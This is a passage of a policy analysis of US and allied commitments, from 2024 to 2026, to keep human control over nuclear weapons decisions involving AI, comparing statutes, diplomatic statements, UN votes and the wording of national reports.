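Sullivan defended the statement as a first step. "You need to start somewhere", he told reporters, and human control of the decision was a straightforward choice. He saw a long-term danger in two nuclear powers with advanced AI being unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. Chris McGuire, who had first suggested the American pledge, said on ChinaTalk that Chinese officials are "rarely willing to say anything on nuclear policy", so getting even one sentence from them was unusual. China's position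 had also shifted at least slightly since September.

Sullivan's other answers are the main evidence that neither side gave up anything by making the statement. He did not believe anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. If he was right, neither government had to cancel a programme or change a procedure. He would not predict further steps, and when a reporter asked whether Donald Trump's incoming team had given any assurance that it would carry out the agreement, he answered "No, obviously not."

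*Beyond the Rome Declaration*, a later paper by the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, calls the statement an "encouraging precedent" but criticizes the two governments for not defining how it should work in practice. The paper sets out minimum conditions that the Lima sentence does not require: leaders would have to know when an assessment came from AI, be able to challenge its assumptions and stated confidence, and have the authority and time to disregard it.

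Both descriptions are accurate, and the disagreement is about how much a promise matters when the country making it gives up nothing. The commission had hoped that such promises would reassure rivals. But nobody can inspect the relevant systems, so a government that secretly planned to automate its launch decisions would have lost nothing by agreeing to the sentence in Lima. Washington therefore learned very little about China's plans from the statement. The statement did give each side a public position to quote to the other later, and it gave officials an agreed starting point for negotiating something more specific, which Biden had about two months left in office to do.

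### Congress writes its own version

Congress had already considered a much stricter rule. In April 2023 Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon, or choose targets for one, with any autonomous weapon system not under "meaningful human control". Neither chamber passed the bill, and it expired with that Congress on 3 January 2025, though some reports from 2026 wrongly describe it as law.

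Congress did pass section 1638 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2025, which became law on 23 December 2024, according to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle D* (2024). The text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, is two paragraphs long, and its title begins with "Sense of Congress".

The first paragraph is a "sense of Congress", meaning an opinion. Congress welcomed the "considered use" of AI to make strategic communications and early warning networks more secure, to make planning more efficient so as to reduce the risk of collateral damage, and to model how weapons work, which helps the government maintain its stockpile without test explosions. Congress added that the government must take "particular care" that AI does not make the country's most critical strategic assets easier to compromise.

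The second paragraph states a policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Congress named three things here: the functioning of weapons systems, the validation of messages from command authorities, and "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of" the president's decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The wording of section 1638 comes from older nuclear safety practice, in which positive human actions include the key turns of a missile crew. It writes those actions, and the codes that prove an order genuine, into law. But the human-action principle covers only "execution". The section drops the word "informing" and moves the tasks it referred to, such as early warning and planning, to the paragraph about opportunities. It would therefore allow a network in which AI produced all the information shown to the president, as long as people still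 carried out the order.

Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) linked the provision to the policy that Biden and China had endorsed in Lima. The two are part of the same effort, but the Lima sentence covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the human-action principle in section 1638 covers what happens after that decision.

### Why "should not compromise" is not a ban

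Supporters of section 1638 described it as stronger than it is. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a press release from Encode, an advocacy group that helped write the provision, credits it with "ensuring" that final authorization stays under human control and calls it the first US policy on AI in nuclear command. The section does not directly address final authorization, and both the NPR and the October framework came earlier. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* describes Congress as directing that nuclear weapons "must remain under meaningful human control", but the policy statement contains neither "must" nor "meaningful human control".

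An enforceable ban forbids a particular official to do a particular thing and attaches a consequence. The 2023 bill would have worked that way, because officials may not spend money when Congress has forbidden it, and auditors can trace the payments. Section 1638 contains no such prohibition. It does not cut off funds, require a report or certification to Congress, or assign any office to check compliance. It also leaves "compromise" undefined. If the Pentagon automated a step in the launch sequence and declared that the principle of positive human action was intact because other human steps remained, an inspector could not use the statute's text to prove it wrong.

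The sentence is also poorly worded. Its literal meaning is that safeguards should not be compromised "through" the principle of human action, but the intended meaning must be that AI should not compromise the principle itself.

Even so, congressional staff can cite the section when they question a budget request, and Pentagon lawyers have to take it into account when they review a new system. The section also has no expiry date.

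### In force on 20 January 2025

When Trump took office on 20 January 2025, the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had not been replaced. Its sentence on the human in the loop was still declaratory policy, though the new administration could replace or disown it. The Lima sentence and the Seoul blueprint also remained in place, as political commitments that Trump had not made himself. The November 2023 declaration was still in place but no longer had a nuclear clause, and the 2023 bill had lapsed.

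Only two of the texts had legal or administrative force inside the United States. The framework's ban was binding on the Pentagon and covered both informing and executing, but a new president could revoke it, and his deputies could amend it. Agencies had 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to start applying the accompanying safeguards for high-impact AI. The memorandum's future was also uncertain, because Biden had issued it under a 2023 executive order on AI that the Republican platform promised to cancel. Only Congress could change Section 1638, but it covered only the execution of an order and set out what the government "should" do. No statute required a human to have any part in the warning, the advice or the options that reach a president.

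## What the second Trump administration has said, January 2025 to May 2026

The second Trump administration continued to affirm the pledge in public. The wording varied, but no known statement from this period withdraws it. American diplomats repeated the pledge at the United Nations in October 2025, and a Pentagon official repeated part of it to a newspaper in February 2026. The Pentagon's policy chief later told the Senate that he planned no new Nuclear Posture Review and praised the declaratory policy of 2018, which had no such pledge. The government then included a reworded version of the pledge in its report to the NPT Review Conference that spring.

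### At the United Nations, October 2025

The First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament, debates nuclear weapons every autumn. In its main statement to the 2025 debate, the United States (2025) defended its record, including a 90 percent cut in its arsenal, and criticized Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. It also promised to work on risk reduction at the coming Review Conference. The statement did not mention AI or human control, so it was unclear from the statement whether the pledge still stood under the new president.

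A second American statement was much more explicit. The acting US representative to the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, used a right of reply, which lets a delegation answer others' remarks, to make the American commitment "very clear". The representative said the United States "remains committed" to a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions "to initiate and terminate nuclear weapons employment". The US mission in Geneva published the remarks, dated 21 October. This is almost exactly the sentence that the Biden administration published in 2022, except that it omits the words "in all cases".

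The diplomat also stood by the separate commitment that the United States had made with Britain and France, which the three governments repeated together ten days later. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered on behalf of all three, explained that they could not support a new resolution on AI in nuclear command because they thought it gave too little weight to the possible benefits of AI. They also repeated what they called a long-standing promise to keep "human control and involvement" in "all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on nuclear use. The wording, including the word "control", is the same as in their 2022 paper to the NPT Review Conference.

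A French diplomat read that statement, but Washington clearly adopted it. The United States' *Explanation of vote* (2025), its account of how it voted on nuclear resolutions, does not mention AI but ends by referring the committee to the joint statement. An American delegate read the explanation aloud on 3 November and, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), added that the joint statement "expands on our position".

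In the same speech, the delegate explained why the United States had voted against a resolution on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would ban all nuclear test explosions. The delegate said that several of the resolution's paragraphs were inconsistent with US policy or "undergoing policy review", and that the United States was not currently seeking to ratify the treaty. American diplomats were therefore willing to tell the committee when an inherited policy was in doubt. They gave no such warning about human control, which makes it less likely that they were repeating the pledge out of habit.

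### Two strategies and an omission

The administration's main strategy documents, the 2025 National Security Strategy and the January 2026 National Defense Strategy, are less informative. *Trump's New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the nuclear content of both. In each, the administration asked for a robust, credible and modern deterrent. In the defence strategy, it added that nuclear forces should help with "escalation management", meaning control over how far a conflict grows, and that the country must never be open to nuclear blackmail. CSIS found the defence strategy light on detail about nuclear posture, and its account of the two documents does not mention who or what takes part in a decision to use nuclear weapons.

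The Arms Control Association lists what each nuclear power has promised about human control, and last reviewed the list in July 2026. The American entries go from the December 2024 statute to the 2026 national report, with nothing from the two strategies or the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy. This is weak evidence that none of the three contains the pledge, because the list also omits the October 2025 statements and a Pentagon official's statement in February.

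Even if it were certain that the administration had left out a sentence about a human in the loop, that would be poor evidence of a change in policy, because it has left out a more prominent commitment without abandoning it. CSIS points out that the defence strategy has no explicit commitment to protect US allies with nuclear weapons. Allies have relied on that protection for decades, and CSIS thought its absence could be either a blunder or a deliberate signal. Officials then restated the commitment several times. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defence for policy, told a meeting of NATO defence ministers, "We will continue to provide the U.S. extended nuclear deterrent."

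The pledge may also be missing because the Pentagon published its January 2026 defence strategy without a Nuclear Posture Review. In 2022 it published the two together and put the pledge in the review.

### A hypothetical missile attack

The February statement came out of a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses", but Anthropic would not let the US government use Claude for surveillance of US citizens or for autonomous weapons. Claude was then one of the few AI models available for classified work, so the Pentagon could not easily ignore the restriction.

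The nuclear part of the dispute began with a hypothetical question. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reports that in early December 2025 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to suppose that hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and that Anthropic's models could stop them. Michael asked whether the company would refuse to help because of its rule on autonomous weapons.

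The two sides disagree about Amodei's answer. People familiar with the administration told Albergotti that Amodei said the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack, which outraged Michael. An Anthropic spokesman called that "patently false" and said that every version of the contract language the company proposed would have allowed missile defence. People familiar with the company's view said it had offered to exempt missile defence from the ban on autonomous weapons. In a meeting with Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth on 24 February, Amodei repeated that Claude could be used to automate missile defence. The Pentagon gave the company until 5:01 pm that Friday to accept its terms.

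The Washington Post published its own report that Friday, 27 February, and described the hypothetical as a nuclear attack. It quoted an unnamed senior defence official, who said it "remains the Department's policy" to keep a human in the loop for "all decisions on whether to employ nuclear weapons". The official added that no plan to hand that decision to AI was "under consideration".

Michael asked about shooting missiles down. Firing an interceptor is not nuclear employment, so the Pentagon could automate all of missile defence without breaking the pledge. Albergotti's account does not mention any request to let Claude launch nuclear weapons, or any refusal by Anthropic to allow it. Both sides say they wanted the same thing on missile defence.

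However, intercepting a missile and retaliating for it both require someone or something to first detect the missile and judge that the attack is real. If an AI model made that judgement to aim interceptors, the result would probably also reach the officers who brief the president. The model would then be informing a nuclear decision. The 2022 pledge covers that role, but the official's statement does not.

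The official's statement covers much less than the pledge. It concerns only decisions on *whether* to use nuclear weapons, so it has the same gaps as the sentence that Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima. The statement is arguably clearer than the 2022 text on one point. "All decisions" would include later strikes in a war as well as the first, whereas the Pentagon's earlier promise about decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use left it unclear whether strikes in the middle of a war were covered.

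The word "remains" is useful evidence of continuity, because the official was describing a policy that already existed. But an anonymous remark to a newspaper is easy to disown, and "under consideration" describes only the moment when the official spoke. The official was also describing Pentagon policy, which cannot bind the president, who makes the decision.

### No formal posture review

Four days later, on 3 March, Colby testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee. "I don't think we plan to do a kind of formal nuclear posture review", he said, as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *U.S. Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026). He went on to call "the declaratory policy and so forth" of Trump's first term "very good". Two days after that, he told a House committee that the department was thinking about a nuclear strategy, aimed at a few problems that he could not discuss in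 public. (The Pentagon soon confirmed a "nuclear strategy review", mainly about the size of the force and possible new weapons.)

If Colby meant that the 2018 review had replaced the 2022 one as a whole, the pledge had lost its main text.

Colby probably meant less than that. Declaratory policy usually refers to the circumstances in which a country would use nuclear weapons, and the two administrations differed on this. The 2018 review left room for a nuclear response to major non-nuclear attacks. Liang (2026), in *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*, explains that the Biden administration did not fully reject this option, but limited it to a "narrow range" of attacks with very severe consequences. The Biden administration also aimed to declare eventually that the sole purpose of US nuclear weapons was to deter nuclear attack. Both Liang and Air & Space Forces Magazine use this difference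 to explain Colby's remark, and neither connects the remark with human control.

The layout of the 2022 review supports the same reading, because the pledge is not in the passage headed "Declaratory Policy". Colby could therefore return to the 2018 policy on when to use nuclear weapons without changing the pledge. His "and so forth" is too vague to settle the matter, and the quoted testimony does not include a question about it.

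Colby did make American policy harder to look up. Without a new posture review, outsiders had to choose between the 2018 review, which an official had just praised, and a newer one that nobody had cancelled. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), a standard reference for diplomats at treaty meetings, came out on 24 April. It reprinted parts of the 2018 review as declared US policy, along with extracts from the 2025 National Security Strategy, because the administration had suggested that it would not carry out its own review. This was reasonable, but a delegate who turned to the 2018 text would not have found the pledge there.

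On 17 March, Robert Kadlec, the assistant secretary of defence responsible for nuclear deterrence, and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of STRATCOM, testified about nuclear policy to a House subcommittee. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a Virginia think tank, reprinted Kadlec's prepared statement and excerpts from Correll's. Kadlec's statement did not mention AI. He wrote that nuclear forces must give the president "credible options to manage escalation". This assumes a human decision-maker but does not address how much of the work of preparing those options a machine might do. He mentioned command and control only as one of several things the country was paying to modernize at once.

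Correll did mention AI, along with autonomous systems and quantum sensors, as one of several technologies "reshaping the character of war". His worry about nuclear command was that enemies would break the network. He told the subcommittee that China was working to undermine it with missiles that can destroy satellites and equipment that jams their encrypted links. Such attacks could stop a president's order from getting through, which is the "always" half of the "always/never" demand on the system, while the pledge deals with the "never" half. That danger also gives a military its best reason to automate, since a system that can act without a distant commander does not need the link.

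### The report to the Review Conference

The fullest statement came in the US national report to the 2026 NPT Review Conference. Parties to the treaty use such reports to describe how they are carrying it out. As the Arms Control Association quotes it, the United States promised to "retain – in all cases – a human 'in the loop'" for "informing and executing" any decision by the president "to initiate or terminate nuclear weapons employment".

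The Arms Control Association dates the report to May 2026, but it almost certainly came out in April. In a statement by the United States (2026) to the conference on 1 May, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that Washington had "recently released" the report and had held an event to discuss it the day before, so it must have been available by 30 April. The association also says the report came out before the conference, which was already under way on 27 April.

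This version carries more weight than the February one because the government wrote it down, addressed it to the other parties to the treaty and invited them to discuss it. It also covers all three parts of the process: the information that reaches the president, the decision and the orders that follow. Yeaw's speech shows how scattered American policy had become. He named the two strategies as the places where Washington had most recently published its nuclear policies, then mentioned the national report separately. He said nothing about AI. The conference ended on 22 May without agreement on a final document (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*).

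The table shows the administration's statements alongside the original pledge. All promise a human in the loop except the joint statement with France and Britain, which promises "human control and involvement".

| Text | When it applies | What needs a human | Which decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | "In all cases" | "all actions critical to informing and executing" | The president's, "to initiate and terminate nuclear weapon employment" |
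| US right of reply, October 2025 | Not specified | "all actions critical to informing and executing" | The president's, "to initiate and terminate nuclear weapons employment" |
| Joint statement with France and Britain, October 2025 | Not specified | "all actions critical to informing and executing" | "sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapon employment" |
| Pentagon official, February 2026 | Not specified | "all decisions" | "whether to employ nuclear weapons" |
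| National report, April 2026 | "in all cases" | "informing and executing" | The president's, "to initiate or terminate nuclear weapons employment" |

(The Arms Control Association begins its quotation of the 2022 sentence after "In all cases". Anyone comparing the two versions on its page would think that the Trump administration had added the phrase.)

### Editing or a narrower duty

The important change in the national report is that it drops the words "all actions critical to". The Pentagon's 2022 promise covered individual actions, so each critical one needed a human. The government's 2026 version applies to two whole stages, informing and executing, so one person somewhere in each stage might now be enough.

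Suppose that software merges satellite and radar data and rates the probability that an attack is under way, and an officer then reads the rating to the president by phone. That rating is about as critical as anything in the process, so under the 2022 wording a person should have been in the loop when the software produced it. Under the 2026 wording, an official could argue that the officer is the human in the loop for informing the president, even if the officer cannot check the rating. An official could also argue that one crew member who approves the final step is enough for execution, in place of everyone who now checks the order on its way.

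The omission of these words can also be read as broadening the promise. The word "critical" allowed the Pentagon to automate any step it decided was not critical. Without that word, the promise might cover everything that informs the president. But no government could apply it that strictly, because so much of the warning system is already automatic. Officials would have to set their own limit, and the new text gives them even less guidance than the old one on where to set it.

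The simplest explanation is that somebody edited the sentence for style. "Maintain" became "retain", "decisions by the President" became "the President's decisions", and "and" became "or". None of these changes seems to matter. The ending, "initiate or terminate nuclear weapons employment", matches the Biden administration's 2024 framework for national security AI, so the drafter may have combined earlier versions.

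The administration's record in October 2025 is stronger evidence for this. Its diplomats used the full phrase "all actions critical to" twice in two weeks, once alone and once with allies. The first time, they left out "in all cases", which reappeared in the national report. If every missing phrase marked a change of policy, the administration would have dropped the promise for extreme scenarios in October and restored it in April, while narrowing the promise in another way. Careless copying is much more likely. The drafter also kept "informing", the word that someone who wanted to use AI without restriction in warning and planning would have had most reason to delete. The Arms Control Association, which watches this language closely, describes the report as reaffirming existing policy and does not mention the missing words.

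The case for a deliberate narrowing rests mostly on the text itself. Cutting four words saves almost no space, and a drafter who cared only about brevity could have cut "in all cases" instead of setting it off with dashes. The deleted words stated what the Pentagon had to do. The February statement was narrower still, and it came from the Pentagon, which would have to keep the promise. The Pentagon was also pressing an AI company to drop its restrictions on military use, so it had a motive to avoid new limits. But there is no public evidence that it asked for this change, and no official has said that the new wording permits anything the old wording did not.

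Editing is therefore the better explanation for the missing words. It is less reassuring about what happens next, because officials apply the text they have and may never learn why a drafter shortened it. For now, the United States is on record with both versions. An official could quote the national report to defend an automated warning assessment, and a critic could respond with the commitment that the same administration reaffirmed with Britain and France six months before the report, which still includes "all actions critical to".

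## The pledge in diplomacy, 2025 to 2026

The United States wrote its own report to the Review Conference, but the Trump administration has been much less willing to support texts on the same subject written by other countries. In late 2025 it voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command and control. In early 2026 it did not endorse a declaration on military AI, although the Biden administration had endorsed the previous text in that series. Neither step contradicts the pledge. Together they suggest that the administration regards the pledge as a description of US policy, which it will repeat when it chooses but does not want other governments to supervise.

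### What the General Assembly demanded

Mexico began consulting other governments on a resolution in July 2025 and presented its draft to the First Committee on 30 October. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), the Mexican delegate assured the committee that the text had no budget implications and proposed no new mechanism or process. The committee approved it the next day by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. On 1 December the full Assembly adopted it by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. (The figures come from Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a record kept by a disarmament group that follows the committee.)

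In resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly demanded continued "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It urged the nuclear-weapon states to publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" this control and promising that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It asked those states to report voluntarily to international forums, as far as national security allows, on how they were carrying out the policies. It also called for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and put the subject on its agenda for autumn 2026.

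"Demands" is a strong verb, but a General Assembly resolution of this kind is a recommendation and no state has to obey it.

The Assembly's demand covers more of the nuclear system than the 2022 American pledge, which concerns actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision. The demand covers the entire network, including the parts that keep the weapons and crews ready from day to day. But the Assembly may have asked for less human involvement at any single step. An officer who watches an automated warning system and can switch it off arguably has control and oversight of it, yet is on the loop rather than in it. The American system as it works today would probably meet the Assembly's demand, so the United States did not have to reject the resolution to protect its current practice.

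The Assembly also listed what the nuclear powers had already promised, but its account of the American promises is incomplete. It took note of the sentence that Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024, and of the French and British policy of keeping "human control and involvement" in actions critical to informing and executing their decisions. The United States made that commitment jointly with France and Britain in 2022, but the Assembly did not mention the American part in it. A diplomat who relied on the resolution would therefore think that the United States had promised human control only over the decision itself. Timing may explain the omission, since Mexico began its consultations in July 2025 and no known American statement under Trump repeated the pledge until 21 October.

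### How the nuclear-armed states voted

No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution. Mennesson and Harjani's *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. The United Nations lists Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic as the other three states that voted against it.

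In a joint statement with Britain and France, the United States officially objected that the text neglected the possible benefits of AI. The objection has some basis. The Assembly said that malfunctions, intrusion, hallucinations and biases in training data could lead to the accidental or unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. The benefits it mentioned were mostly for disarmament, such as better verification. It did not mention that AI might help a warning team recognize a false alarm, a benefit the National Security Commission on AI had hoped for in 2021.

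But other governments had a similar complaint and did not vote against the resolution. Australia wanted it to say more about the opportunities of AI, but voted for it because it thought the text sent "an important demand signal" about human control. Switzerland also voted for it, although its delegate said the Assembly could have paid more attention to how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Japan, which depends on American nuclear protection, abstained because it wanted a balance between risks and opportunities. So a lack of balance does not fully explain why the United States voted no rather than abstaining.

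Another explanation for the American vote against the nuclear resolution is a general dislike of international rules for AI. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, describes a second resolution from the same session, on military AI in general. The United States had voted for a similar text in 2024 but voted against this one, warning of a "global governance regime" that would put a critical technology under centralized control. Klare considers the nuclear vote consistent with this outlook. That may be right, but the American delegation was speaking about the general resolution, so its warning is not an official explanation of the nuclear vote. Britain and France joined the United States in opposing the nuclear resolution but were not among the five states that voted against the general one, which shows that a government could oppose the nuclear text without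 sharing the American view of AI rules.

Russia objected for different reasons. Its delegate told the committee that governments had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant, so any commitment would be speculative and open to many interpretations. He also thought it counterproductive to separate AI from wider talks on strategic stability, meaning the conditions under which no nuclear power has a reason to strike first. In his view, such talks belonged mainly among nuclear-armed states.

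The point about definitions is a good one, and it applies to the American pledge too, since the Pentagon has never said which actions are "critical". But it is also an argument for the discussions the Assembly had asked for. Switzerland voted in favour but similarly criticised the text for not addressing what is specific about human control of nuclear weapons or explaining concretely how the follow-up should work.

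### Voting no while keeping the pledge

A state votes on a resolution as a whole, so it may agree with the central principle and still reject the text because of a preamble, a request for information or a plan for future debates. A delegation can put this distinction on record in an explanation of vote, as the three allies did. Their vote did not change any national policy, and a vote in favour would not have created one.

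The resolution also asked governments to go beyond agreeing with a principle and publish doctrines "operationalizing" human control. Such a doctrine has to say something about which steps a person must take and which a machine may take, and the United States classifies much of how its nuclear command system works. The Assembly tried to address this concern about secrecy by making the reports voluntary and exempting anything that would harm national security. Even so, other states can keep asking why a government has not answered the request.

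Delegations in the committee can ask for a separate vote on any paragraph of a resolution. The United States, Britain, France and Russia all requested votes on this resolution, either on parts of it or on the whole. Reaching Critical Will records separate votes on only two paragraphs. One listed AI's technical flaws, and the full Assembly kept it by 104 votes to 7, with 47 abstentions. Switzerland abstained on that paragraph in committee because it seemed to mix up ordinary digital faults with weaknesses specific to AI, and might overstate the danger. The other paragraph put the subject on the next year's agenda and passed by 104 to 8, with 44 abstentions.

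There was no separate vote on the paragraph demanding human control, so the critics seem to have objected less to that demand than to the account of the risks and the prospect of more debate. But the United States also passed up an easy way to show its support, which was to ask for a separate vote on that paragraph, vote for it, and then reject the text as a whole.

The American delegation had another reason to dislike a new agenda item. On 3 November its delegate asked sponsors to bring back their annual nuclear resolutions only every two or three years, to avoid "having the same contentious votes every year", according to the United Nations transcript. Egypt's delegate said that Mexico had given up a considerable part of the text's ambition in search of agreement, but that the nuclear-weapon states "still elected to turn their back".

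It is unclear whether Mexico or anyone else used the agenda item to propose a successor resolution in autumn 2026. On 4 December 2026, the last scheduled day of a review conference for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on every nuclear-armed state to keep its weapons under human control, and warned about AI (WGAU, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, 2026). No nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty, so the appeal, like the Assembly's resolution, lacked the support of the governments that would have to act on it.

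The United States and China also declined to join the declaration at the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, in A Coruña, Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. China had taken the same position at the 2024 summit in Seoul, but the United States reversed its own. The US refusal is weak evidence about the pledge because the declaration was about military AI in general, and the administration was already voting against similar general texts.

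### The Review Conference and its failure

The NPT Review Conference, held in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, was a more natural place to discuss the pledge. The United States, Britain and France had presented their joint commitment to the previous conference in 2022, and all five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the treaty are parties to the treaty. At least three of the five mentioned human control in their national reports. The United States included its reworded pledge, France cited the 2022 commitment, and Russia used new wording of its own.

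These statements did not lead to a joint position at the conference. The Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) concludes that delegates "failed to address the nexus between AI and nuclear weapons", despite the growing debate about it.

The conference did not break down over AI. Its president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, decided on the last day not to put the eight-page draft forward for adoption because he saw no consensus. Flatoff and Kimball report that several sections caused difficulty, but Viet singled out a sentence saying that Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the American delegation insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran rejected it and also objected that the drafters had removed an earlier passage condemning the US and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

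The conference works by consensus, so a dispute over one paragraph can block the whole document. Any wording on AI in the draft would have been lost, even if every delegation had agreed to it. This was the third review conference in a row to end without a final document. In 2015 the dispute was about a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, and in 2022 about Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant.

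The nuclear powers also failed to agree on a smaller forum. The Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026) describes an American proposal for multilateral "strategic stability talks" on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing. AI in nuclear command was not a named topic, but it could have come up under risk reduction. Sun Xiaobo, China's director-general for disarmament, replied on 29 April that his country had "no interest" in the talks, which he saw as an American attempt to shift the duty to disarm onto others. Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said after the conference that the conditions for such a dialogue were "fundamentally lacking".

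Russia's answer is hard to reconcile with its position in October, when its delegate opposed the Assembly's resolution partly on the grounds that nuclear-armed states should discuss the matter among themselves, as part of strategic stability. Seven months later, Moscow turned down roughly that kind of discussion. China and Russia, for their part, complained that Washington had failed to pursue a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, after it expired in February 2026.

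### Trump, Xi and the Lima sentence

That left direct talks between the United States and China, which had produced the 2024 statement. Trump met Xi in South Korea in October 2025 and again in Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026.

CNAS (2026) reports that in South Korea, China raised AI as a general area for cooperation, but the two sides did not discuss it in depth and had held no follow-up talks by early May. CNAS urged Trump to use the Beijing visit to reaffirm the commitment to human control and to have experts from both governments begin discussing AI in nuclear operations. Reaffirmation was its first suggestion, which makes it unlikely that the presidents had already reaffirmed the commitment in October.

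Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), a report from the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University. Trump also told reporters on 15 May that he had raised "denuclearization" with Xi and received "a very positive response", though China made no commitments. Both sets of talks could leave out the use of AI in nuclear weapons decisions, since a dialogue on AI might never deal with nuclear weapons and talks on nuclear weapons might concentrate on the size of arsenals.

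There is no sign that the May meeting repeated or expanded the 2024 sentence, but there is less evidence than for October. The Arms Control Association's list of commitments, last reviewed in July 2026, still includes only one joint statement by US and Chinese presidents, the one from Lima. The association also found no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put human control into practice. Its list has omitted official statements before, so it could have left out a sentence in either government's account of the visit. Trump said in May that he would meet Xi three more times in 2026.

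China did make a new statement of its own in a white paper on arms control published in November 2025. The government wrote that "human beings take the ultimate responsibility" and that "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". This is broader than the Lima sentence because it applies to weapons systems and not just to the decision to use them. It is also weaker in one respect, because a leader can take ultimate responsibility for a strike that software recommended, or even for one that software began under standing orders. Preventing unauthorized actions is a narrow purpose too, since an automated launch that the leadership had approved in advance would not be unauthorized.

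Changes in China's nuclear forces make this gap more important. According to the Arms Control Association's summary of the 2026 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the institute found that China has worked on systems for launching on warning, which means firing back after sensors detect an attack but before the missiles land. China has also begun to keep some missiles in silos at higher readiness. The institute thinks these changes may mean China is moving towards a strategy that depends on early warning. Under such a strategy, Chinese leaders would have to decide within minutes and rely heavily on information from their sensors and software. The Lima sentence does not cover that information, and the white paper does not explicitly cover it either.

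American and Chinese experts have kept talking through an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security, which the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Tsinghua centre have run since October 2019. Participants from both countries had already published joint work from it, including a piece by Sisson and others in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. In September 2026 Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* offered an American and a Chinese perspective on steps the two governments could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security. Such proposals are not binding, but they let each side test wording on the other before an official has to defend it. That could help if the dialogue agreed in Beijing takes up nuclear weapons.

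### What the other nuclear powers have promised

The Arms Control Association describes the nuclear powers' statements as a "broad but loose consensus" on keeping a human in the loop, and the most recent wording from five of those powers shows that looseness.

| State | Statement | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | National report to the 2026 Review Conference (unofficial machine translation) | "Human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" in the field of nuclear weapons, with strict oversight by the top leadership |
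| United Kingdom | Joint statement with France and the United States, October 2025 | "Human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing its decisions |
| France | National report to the 2026 Review Conference | Refers back to the joint commitment of 2022, which has the same wording |
| India | Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri at the Conference on Disarmament, February 2026 | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" |
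| Pakistan | Reply to a UN resolution on military AI | Supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" |

Britain and France are closest to the American pledge, since they alone among the five explicitly include the information behind a decision and the steps that carry it out. India and Pakistan promise control over decisions, much as Biden and Xi did, although India's phrase "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" could also cover moving them or raising their alert level. Pakistan went further in 2024, when it endorsed the Seoul text on informing and executing. Russia's formula is the hardest to interpret, because people could play a "decisive role" in a system like Perimeter by choosing to switch it on, even if the system then ordered retaliation without them. Russia has also opposed using the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements because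 international law does not define it. Pakistan, by contrast, wants all the nuclear-weapon states to endorse the principle using that exact phrase.

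## A new presidential memorandum and a proposed ban in law, June to December 2026

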